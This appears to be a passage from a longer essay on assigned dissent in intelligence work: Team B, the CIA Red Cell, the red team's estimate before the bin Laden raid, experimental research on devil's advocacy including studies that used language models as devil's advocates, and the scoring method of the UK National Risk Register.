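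The fullest public account of the Team B exercise is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The agencies' own analysts, already at work on the 1976 estimate, became "Team A". Three outside groups received the same data. One studied Soviet air defence, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet objectives. Members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing all three groups.

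The third group is the one people usually mean by Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the strategist William Van Cleave, the young arms-control official Paul Wolfowitz and several generals were among those who attended its first meeting on 18 August. One of the generals, Daniel Graham, had tried two years earlier to give the agencies a permanent devil's advocate. Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran of Cold War policy who had long warned about Soviet power.

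Team B disagreed with the official estimates mainly about what the Soviet leaders wanted. American planners thought in terms of mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if each can destroy the other even after being hit first. Team B accused the analysts of interpreting Soviet weapons as if the Soviets thought the same way. Soviet military writers treated nuclear war like any other war, with a winner and a loser. Team B concluded that the Soviet leaders were building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. The analysts were more cautious in the 1976 estimate. They allowed that Moscow might be seeking the ability to win a nuclear war, but thought it could not be sure of success.

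What analysts assume about a government's aims affects how they judge its weapons. A new bomber or underground shelter can look like preparation to win a nuclear war or like defence by a government that fears attack. Team B had good reason to complain that the official analysts paid too little attention to Soviet aims. But it settled on a single explanation, that the Soviet Union had a grand strategy for victory, and then interpreted the weapons to fit it.

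### How Team B's claims fared

Team B's forecasts were inaccurate. The group described the Soviet economy as large and expanding and expected it to pay for rapid military modernisation, but growth was slowing. It also thought the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the country had fewer than half that number by then. After most of the records became public, Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet military policy and former American diplomat, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong, according to *Team B*.

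Team B's weakest reasoning was about submarines. Its report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), found no evidence that the Soviets had a system in service that could find American submarines without listening for them. But because the team believed the Soviets had put so much effort into the research, it suggested that such a system might already be working in secret. It treated the absence of evidence as a possible sign of Soviet success. Colonel Kashi of Israel's Revision Department also started from a weapon that an enemy might plausibly want, but he then searched the files and found reports that pointed to it.

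Later evidence also undermined the fear that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, connects this fear to Team B and to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for higher defence spending. Podvig argues that even with this ability, the Soviet Union probably could not have gained much politically, because the outcome of an attack would have been highly uncertain and the United States would still have had formidable forces to retaliate with.

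Defenders of Team B have a reasonable case against the estimates it set out to correct. In separate views attached to the Senate report, Senator Malcolm Wallop described ten years of official error. When the Soviet missile build-up began, the analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American total. When it came close, they thought it unlikely to go much further, and when it did, they doubted that it wanted decisive superiority. The analysts underestimated Soviet ambitions each time, and the board was entitled to ask why.

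Wallop's colleague Daniel Patrick Moynihan also defended the choice of members, arguing that if the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong, it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. The CIA's declassified commentary, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but concedes that intelligence officers had done too little to understand Soviet motives. Team B still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the report and argues that some of the habits it criticised, such as studying each weapons programme in isolation, still distort American assessments of adversaries.

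Wallop and Moynihan both wanted people to judge a challenge group by whether it was right. The Senate committee had declined to do this and considered only procedure. The senators' test is better, but it does not help Team B's case. Team B could be right that earlier estimates had been too low and still be wrong about what came next, and it was Team B's own claims that readers would act on.

The committee thought the technical teams and the official analysts had both gained from arguing point by point. But it wrote that the choice of members for the team on Soviet objectives had left the outcome "predetermined". The agencies made things worse by sending relatively junior analysts to debate famous authorities. Team B also spent much of its time attacking old estimates, although it had agreed to produce alternatives to parts of the new one.

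Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that doves had never dominated the official side. The Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department, and every participating agency could record a dissent.

Team B changed the estimate less than its reputation suggests. It finished its report on 1 December 1976 and the agencies issued the estimate on 21 December, according to *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*, a CIA list. Five days later *The New York Times* carried a leaked account, and the press reported that Team B had turned the estimate around by 180 degrees, which the Senate committee said was untrue. The leak mattered more than Team B's effect on the estimate, because it made one side of a secret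 dispute public. By early 1978, Moynihan wrote, Team B's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability".

### Iraq and al-Qaeda before 2003

A quarter of a century later, another group of challengers, inside the Pentagon, also moved an assessment towards confrontation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, set up a small team to reread the raw intelligence on links between terrorist groups and states. In August and September 2002, members of his office briefed the defense secretary, the director of central intelligence and White House staff on Iraq and al-Qaeda. They described a mature, cooperative relationship between the two, while the CIA's analysts saw scattered contacts and little proof of cooperation.

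One disputed item was a supposed meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The briefers listed it as a known contact, though the CIA and the FBI could not confirm that it happened. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, later found no evidence of an operational relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the affair in 2007 and found that Feith's office had broken no law but had acted inappropriately, because its briefings did not clearly show where they departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that his staff had been criticising intelligence, as policy officials are free to do. Officials should question their analysts, but the White House briefing included a slide attacking the agencies' methods, which the briefers left out when they spoke to the director of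 central intelligence, the person best placed to answer the criticism.

### The CIA Red Cell

American officials had ignored an accurate challenge before 11 September too. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration formed a red team of six or seven security experts, who repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. They reported this, but the agency did little to make the airlines improve. Micah Zenko, who researches red teams, described the case at the launch of his book on the subject, as recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*.

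The CIA itself had hardly tried the method on terrorism. Its inspector general later found only one piece of alternative analysis by the main analytical group in the agency's Counterterrorist Center. Members of the group said they had not had the luxury of doing more. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, ordered a new unit within two days of the attacks. He named it the "Red Cell" because the name sounded conspiratorial, and he asked its members to make senior officials uncomfortable.

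Tenet staffed the Red Cell much as Shryock had proposed in 1974. The first six or seven members included no terrorism experts, on the theory that specialists are the least likely to reframe their own subject. According to an account reposted by the blog Isegoria, the group had one Middle East specialist. It mixed junior and senior CIA analysts with an officer who ran spies and an analyst from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications.

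The Red Cell wrote memos of about three pages, with titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy". In "The View from Usama's Cave", its analysts speculated about Osama bin Laden's thinking. They meant such papers to provoke thought. The papers carried a distinctive stamp as a warning not to mistake them for the CIA's considered judgement, and the Pentagon's briefings on Iraq had carried no such warning.

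A stamp can also make a paper easy to dismiss. At the launch, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Zenko he suspected that once a unit calls itself a red team, officials write its members off as gadflies. Zenko agreed that people had grown used to the Red Cell. Philip Mudd, who helped run the Counterterrorist Center, did not object to its papers but always asked what he was supposed to do with them, which was nearly the same question a national intelligence officer had asked in 1974.

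The CIA's remedy was to time the papers to the president's schedule, since nobody in the White House would read about a problem that was not on the agenda. This makes a memo more likely to influence a decision, but it makes the unit less likely to raise a subject that nobody has asked about. Two Red Cell papers from March 2003 discussed what might follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. The second appeared on the 18th, two days before the invasion. These papers could help officials manage the crisis, but they were not about whether Iraq had the weapons that Washington was going to war over.

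Two later memos show the range of the Red Cell's work. The Council on Foreign Relations lists a February 2010 paper on what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". It required American officials to imagine themselves as the source of the danger, which is a real change of viewpoint. A March 2010 paper covered how to maintain western European support for the war in Afghanistan. It took that aim as given and examined how public opinion might threaten it.

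Congress made alternative analysis, which it noted is commonly called red-team analysis, a legal duty in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act made the new director of national intelligence responsible for ensuring that the agencies carry it out. A 2007 directive told analysts to include alternatives "where appropriate". Officials can therefore be at fault for failing to produce a counter-argument, but these rules do not require anyone to answer one.

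Much of the agencies' response consisted of techniques that analysts apply to their own drafts, such as listing the assumptions behind a judgement or comparing several hypotheses. Managers found these easier to accept than an outside critic. Zenko doubts that people who work together every day can simply decide to think differently, and he compares internal checking to marking your own homework. The comparison is a little harsh, since these techniques may catch plain errors, but it explains why they are no substitute for an independent office.

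### The Red Cell and the Army's school today

The Red Cell continued after Tenet's tenure and expanded beyond terrorism. In *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, a history in the CIA's own journal, Clement reports that it came to cover most regions and subjects and describes it as still operating. Marchio judged it a success in December 2023. The CIA publishes little about the unit, so its size and influence in 2026 are uncertain.

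In 2006 the Army founded a red-team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Its purpose was to help students escape the influence of Western military thought, according to the U.S. Army (2014). It trained officers to lead red teams and to see a conflict as people in another culture might. In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, announced that the Army would stop funding it from 1 October 2021 and spend its $2.5 million on other priorities. *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020), a blog post by the consultancy Red Team Thinking, quotes his warning that the armed forces would lose their ability to train red teamers. The school appears to have closed on schedule.

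A former Special Forces commander told Coffee or Die, a military news site, that the decision was shortsighted and reminded him of the years after Vietnam, when the Army decided it would never fight another counterinsurgency. Other critics saw money moving towards high-technology war with Russia or China. The school's cost was tiny by the Army's standards, but that did little to protect it, perhaps because few people's careers depended on keeping it.

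### A reactor and a compound

Challenge groups have been more useful on narrow factual questions. In the spring of 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs of a building in the Syrian desert that looked like a nuclear reactor. Four years after the mistake over Iraq's weapons, the officials were wary of being wrong again. According to later accounts, Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, had one group argue that the building was a reactor and another that it was something else. The second group could not find an explanation that fitted the evidence better.

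American intelligence officials expressed high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. They did not publish a percentage for either judgement. The second judgement mattered more for a decision to attack. President Bush declined to bomb the building, and Israel destroyed it that September. International inspectors later concluded that it was very likely a reactor.

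In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) collects the numerical estimates that President Obama heard, which came with a good deal of confusion.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | 95 per cent |
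| Most participants | about 80 per cent |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60 per cent |
| Red team | 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the account |

emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), a blog post quoting the journalist Bob Woodward, gives the figure of 40 per cent to Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center. Obama complained that the range disguised uncertainty, and settled on fifty-fifty.

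Friedman and Zeckhauser think that he went too low. If 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent are equally believable, the right figure is their average, about 69 per cent. They would give the red team's 40 per cent less weight, since its members had instructions to slant their reading of the evidence towards doubt. Leaving it out would raise the average to 78 per cent. Morell said that the advisers had all seen the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience. His own caution came partly from having worked on the Iraq estimates.

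Whether to discount the red team's estimate depends on what its members were asked to do. The Associated Press (2011) described a team of terrorism experts whom Obama convened shortly before the raid to take a fresh look. They doubted that bin Laden would risk having as many visitors as the compound did. If a fresh look was their whole task, their estimate deserved the same weight as anyone else's, but a low estimate was to be expected if they had been asked to argue that he wasn't there. Either way, their point about visitors deserved an answer, and intelligence officers could look for one.

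The gap between 40 and 95 per cent may also have mattered less than it seemed. Suppose that catching bin Laden was worth B and that raiding the wrong house would cost C, in whatever units the president liked. The raid was worth ordering if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that he was there. At 40 per cent, B had to be more than one and a half times C. A president who valued the capture at twice the cost of a mistake would have gone ahead on the red team's figure, and on everyone else's. Waiting was a third choice, which made sense only if new evidence was likely to change p. Friedman and Zeckhauser accordingly want analysts to say how far their estimate might move as information comes in.

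Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. This does not prove the red team wrong, since something with a 40 per cent chance happens fairly often. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the CIA Red Cell's work before the raid as a red-teaming success. That seems fair if success means making the president's advisers test their evidence, though the doubts did not change the decision.

### Who picks the critics

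Around 1960 many American officials believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but no such gap existed. In his defence of Team B, Moynihan wrote that a Team B in 1962 might have been made up of people who had been sceptical of the gap. The same procedure, with the same access to secrets, would then have produced a challenge less alarmed than the official view.

In 1976 the advisory board already thought the estimates were too mild. It framed the question to suit that belief and helped choose a team whose members shared it. Feith's office likewise chose its own staff to look for links between terrorists and states, and such a search will usually find some. In 2005 a presidential commission on the failure over Iraq's weapons recommended that the agencies set up contrarian groups, but said these must not merely "take a harder line", which it named as the flaw of Team B. The Senate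 committee had proposed broadly representative panels for the same reason. Moynihan replied that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative. He was probably right, but a panel is still easier to defend if its sponsor didn't need a particular answer.

The sponsors in 2007 and 2011 both stood to lose badly from a mistake, and both asked a question that had a definite answer. In 2007 Bush's advisers wanted to avoid another intelligence failure, and in 2011 Obama had to decide whether to send men into Pakistan. The Red Cell had a looser brief, to be different, and its papers had no consistent direction.

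Members of the advisory board's modern successor, the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, recently reviewed hundreds of CIA reports, and in February 2026 the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, retracted or ordered revisions to 19 of them on grounds of bias. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, written by a former intelligence officer for The Contrarian, examines the three that the CIA released, on subjects such as the role of gender in extremism, and finds no failure of method. Team B had at least left the official estimate in place alongside its own, so readers could compare the two.

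The choice of question also determines which dangers are left out of the debate. The Senate committee noted that Team A and Team B, despite their differences, both confined themselves to the arms race. Neither paid much attention to forces in the world that Washington and Moscow had not started and could not control.

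## Experiments on assigned dissent

Experimenters can test the effect of assigned dissent by giving the same problem to many groups, appointing a critic in some of them and comparing what the groups produce. That comparison isn't possible for the debate over the Abbottabad compound, which nobody can rerun without a red team.

### Business cases

Most of the early experiments come from management research and compare three ways of reaching a decision. In *consensus*, members discuss the problem until they agree. In *devil's advocacy*, some members draw up a plan and others criticize it, without having to propose an alternative. *Dialectical inquiry* also requires the critics to produce a rival plan based on contrary assumptions.

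The best-known comparison is by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986), who gave small groups of business students a company's strategic problem. Judges rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, which both use conflict, did better than consensus on both measures, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to go on working together. The quality scores are judges' ratings of answers to one case, so it is unclear how large the advantage would be in an intelligence agency.

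In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared the quality of each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either form of conflict did significantly better than their members' average, and consensus groups did not. Having to argue seems to have made the groups use knowledge their members already had.

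Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the opposite of the 1986 result, but those groups took longer to finish. The study also divided groups by how complex their members' thinking was, leaving only about six groups for each combination of method and complexity. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business simulation game, found dialectical inquiry better than both devil's advocacy and consensus for a company's long-term position. Its participants also liked dialectical inquiry best, contrary to earlier experiments.

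A challenge unit can write short criticisms, as in devil's advocacy, or full opposing cases, as in dialectical inquiry. Israel's Revision Department does both, and its formal *Ipcha Mistabra* papers are closer to dialectical inquiry. The experiments give little reason to prefer either method.

*The Boundaries Extended* tested experienced managers as well as undergraduates, and *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) tested fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning. But the managers were working on an exercise, and nobody's promotion depended on the plan the critics attacked.

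Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. In many of these experiments, the comparison group had read a single expert's report with no criticism of it. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, likewise describe past research as showing that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve on such "expert-based" methods.

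That comparison fits Israel in 1973 well, and it supports giving ministers a paper arguing the opposite view. It does not show whether someone paid to disagree is more useful to a government than the kind of second agency the Agranat Commission wanted, which would study the same question and report its own view.

### Critics who mean it

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent much of her career studying that difference. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments attributed to three other people, which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some versions the third person agreed too, and in others he argued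 for a high award. Some participants believed that this was his true opinion and others knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, but his arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and noted which were the participants' own and which repeated somebody else's. The devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more support for their initial view. The sincere dissenter did more to make them think about the case in new ways.

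One possible explanation is that people discount an advocate because they cannot tell what he believes. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with three kinds of advocate: one whom participants knew to believe his assigned position, one whom they knew not to believe it, and one whose beliefs they did not know. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed, and sincere dissent did better than all three.

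In the experiment, having the role of devil's advocate weakened the dissent even when everyone knew that the advocate believed his own case. This is the most awkward result for a challenge unit. A defender of the Revision Department might call Colonel Even a sincere dissenter, since he seems to have believed what he wrote about Lebanon, but his role could still have weakened his dissent. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth explains that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. That explanation fits an advocate who disbelieves his case better than one who believes it.

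These results are compatible with those of the business experiments. The management researchers mostly compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. An assigned critic could easily be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one.

Nemeth's finding that the original view grew stronger is harder to reconcile with better decisions, but the procedure may explain it. In the 1986 experiment, the members who had drawn up the plan had to revise it until the critics could accept it. In Nemeth's, participants read the objection and wrote down their thoughts, but never had to answer it. If so, requiring a reply matters more than whether the critic is sincere, but no one has run an experiment to separate the two effects. Nemeth measured thoughts and proposals rather than decisions, so her results do not show that groups with an assigned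 advocate make bad decisions.

However, she told Behavioral Scientist that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenge frees other people to disagree even when the challenger is wrong. So even an unpersuasive paper from an official devil's advocate might encourage a sergeant with better evidence to send her own.

### Tests on working analysts

The analysis of competing hypotheses is the best-studied of the techniques that American analysts apply to their own drafts. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks how well each item fits each explanation. He then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which should make it harder to collect only the facts that support the one he already preferred.

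Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts weigh evidence against several explanations, have been discouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the technique or to work as they liked on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. Analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

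A related paper by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who used no set method were slightly more accurate than those who used the grid. The researchers improved accuracy far more by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging the analysts' answers. Together the two steps cut the average error by 61 per cent.

These experiments tested self-criticism, so they don't show that an outside critic would fail, and the poor results may only confirm what Zenko said about people who mark their own homework. But they do show that a sensible procedure can fail with professionals, and that an agency could find this out at little expense before requiring everyone to use it. Averaging is also limited to the hypotheses analysts have already listed, so it can't add a coastal missile that nobody thought of.

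### Hawkish bias in groups

None of these experiments measured whether dissent makes people less hawkish. The closest evidence is about ordinary group discussion. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments on reactive devaluation, taking risks to avoid a loss, and the *intentionality bias*, a readiness to assume that someone who did harm meant to do it. The experiments compared the size of each bias when participants decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with a leader.

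Neither kind of group significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a "panacea" for poor decisions.

A little algebra shows why adding people may not help. Suppose each member's estimate of a rival's hostility is the truth plus two errors, a bias *b* that everyone shares and a personal error *e* that varies from one member to the next. The error in the average of *n* members' estimates is then

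b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

If the personal errors are independent and centred on zero, they tend to cancel as the group grows, so the second term shrinks towards zero. But the shared bias is as large in a cabinet of twenty as in one minister. De Dreu and Weingart cite research consistent with this, in which teams gained more from members whose recommendations were uncorrelated than from members who duplicated one another.

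A devil's advocate might offset *b*, because the assignment forces him to argue in a direction that nobody in the room would choose. But he cannot know how large *b* is, so he may push too far or not far enough. Kertzer and colleagues did not appoint advocates in their groups. No one has yet run the experiment that would matter most to a security agency, in which some groups facing a hostile rival have an assigned dove.

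### Language models as devil's advocates

Since 2024, several research teams have given the role of devil's advocate to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Unlike a human critic, a model has no colleagues to offend or career to protect.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues recruited 350 people online and formed 120 groups, mostly of three. The groups read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw a forecast from a computer model, which the researchers had trained on skewed data so that it did badly on some Black defendants. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, a separate language model argued against either the group's majority or the forecast, and it either spoke once at the start or kept replying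 throughout.

Only one of the four versions, the one that kept arguing against the computer's forecast, made groups significantly more accurate than those without an advocate. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, which for a right-or-wrong answer is roughly seven percentage points at most. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If none of the four versions worked and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would still pass that limit is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, so the finding is weak until someone repeats it.

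The traditional devil's advocate, which argued against the majority, had no significant effect in either version, although only 40 groups had one. People who worked with the most helpful version rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Members of the 1986 consensus groups were happier but produced poorer plans. An agency that judges its critics by how analysts feel about them could easily close an office that improves its analysis.

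A newer experiment found a much larger benefit. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member had some information that the other two lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling its members' information. Intelligence agencies face the same problem, as AMAN did in September 2023.

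Without help, 32.6 per cent of the groups chose correctly, compared with 56.5 per cent of those helped by a language model. It made no difference whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The model did not have the right answer. After each message it scored whether an intervention would help, and it intervened only if the score passed a threshold. It argued against the emerging choice when a group was agreeing too fast, but it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members. The researchers did not test these functions separately, so the results do not show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, if anything.

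The scoring also complicates the result, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may have come from getting a hesitant third member to go along with the other two, even though a devil's advocate is meant to prevent premature agreement. Better information sharing probably also explains some of it. When the model addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the model.

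These participants were all equals, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a setting more like an office in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, and everyone understood that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group made one decision without help and another with a language model. In half the groups, the model raised its own counterarguments. In the rest, it also rephrased and passed on the junior's private objections, so that nobody could tell whose they were.

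The counterarguments raised the juniors' satisfaction with the outcome by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. But the disguised messages made juniors feel less safe about disagreeing, by 1.4 points, and more marginalised, because they watched the seniors dismiss their views. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Across the experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions matched the seniors' preference. The task had no correct answer, so the researchers could not say whether the groups chose well.

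The seniors could not punish the software for dissenting, as they could a human critic, but they also had no reason to listen to it. A reader might take a colonel's signed dissent seriously partly because he is risking something by signing it.

### The critic who is there every week

The laboratory results are a better guide to a single challenge by temporary outsiders, such as Hayden's two groups in 2007, than to a standing office. The students argued over a company case for an hour and then went home, whereas an officer in a challenge unit criticises the same colleagues for years, needs their cooperation to see the files, and may later want a job in their division. De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefits of disagreement break down quickly as a conflict becomes more intense, and a permanent critic has far more time to make enemies.

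Critics of such offices worry most about repetition. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that reorganisation could not eliminate intelligence failures and that most popular remedies had drawbacks of their own. He thought that consulting an official devil's advocate would tend to become a ritual. Colleagues know that objecting is the advocate's job, so they hear him out politely and carry on as before. The office may then do harm, because a leader can truthfully say that he listened to the other side.

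Experiments have hardly tested whether assigned dissent becomes a ritual, since few last long enough for one to form. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which placed a language model as devil's advocate in groups of unequal power, gives a hint that it may. One junior participant welcomed the support, saying "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but another reported ignoring the advocate more and more as the session went on. A colonel who serves as devil's advocate for three years could presumably come to be ignored in the same way.

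Betts's argument is strongest against an advocate who objects to everything, since readers learn nothing from the fact that he objected. The Revision Department partly avoids this problem by choosing its subjects and seldom issuing a formal contrary paper. Its critics can still say that the September 2023 warnings got exactly the reception Betts predicted.

Defenders of these offices reply that the main benefit comes earlier, while analysts are drafting their assessments. Leiden Security and Global Affairs argues that because the Israeli office makes analysts defend their assessments and prepare for criticism, one person's mistake is less likely to go unnoticed. If so, an office can improve an agency's work even if every paper the office writes is rejected. The claim is hard to check from outside because improvements to drafts aren't public. An agency could test it by telling a randomly chosen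 half of its analysts that a critic would read their next paper, then having judges grade all the papers without knowing which analysts had been told.

Research on accountability partly supports the reply and also suggests when it will fail. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to justify what they said. A unit that comments only on finished assessments therefore reaches analysts when they are more likely to defend their conclusions than to question them. It would do better to announce its interest in a subject while the analysts are still undecided, without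 revealing which side it will take.

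## How the UK National Risk Register scores threats and hazards

The UK National Risk Register puts terrorist attacks and floods on a single chart, where ministers can compare them. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how officials choose and score the risks.

### From the 2004 Act to the 2026 edition

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, the emergency services and other "Category 1 responders" to assess, from time to time, the risk of emergencies in which they would have to act. The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* is one of the resulting local registers. The government first published a national register in 2008.

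The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document for departments and local emergency planners. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, runs the assessment. It used to revise the classified document every two years. Departments now update individual risk assessments whenever the evidence or circumstances change, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

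The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios in it, 95 in all. The linked scenarios seem to be variations of risks already listed, such as the separate entries for tidal, river and surface-water flooding.

Seven of the risks are new, according to the Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. They include interference in British democracy, cyber attacks on water companies and police systems, and "digital resilience failure", which officials added after a global computer outage in July 2024. Officials removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because Britain now depends on them less.

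The Cabinet Office calls the register "a planning tool" and stresses that it is not a prediction. That purpose shapes much of the method. Many different disasters create the same needs, such as hospital beds, generators and shelter for evacuated families. Planners who take this all-hazards approach therefore need a varied set of scenarios that together produce most of the likely consequences, rather than a complete list of dangers.

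### One risk, from proposal to score

The loss of drinking water is a useful example of the scoring process because its score has changed so much. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the official investigation into Britain's handling of the pandemic, released older internal guidance that sets out the steps. The government's later descriptions broadly match it.

The department responsible for water would first propose the risk and cite its evidence. A cross-government steering group, chaired by the Cabinet Office, then considers whether to include it. The event must be a civil emergency under the 2004 Act or a serious threat to national security. In general, there should also be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. For an attack, the group can instead accept credible evidence that someone intends to carry it out and is able to, and that Britain is vulnerable.

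Risks that fail these tests go on a list for later review. A risk may fail because it is too unlikely or too mild, it resembles a more likely one, or there isn't enough evidence to assess it.

If the group agrees to include the risk, the department writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst version of the event that its experts find plausible, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For a water failure, it might specify how many people lose their supply and for how long. Every risk gets such a scenario so that nobody compares the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

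The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the period. It also fills in a spreadsheet on seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. Each kind gets a score from 0 to 5, and the Cabinet Office combines these into a single impact score. The likelihood bands and impact levels below are from the 2026 edition, and the example deaths and costs are from the 2025 edition.

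| Score | Likelihood (per cent) | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2 | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1 | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5 | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25 | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25 | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The examples probably still hold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" rating in the new edition still means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

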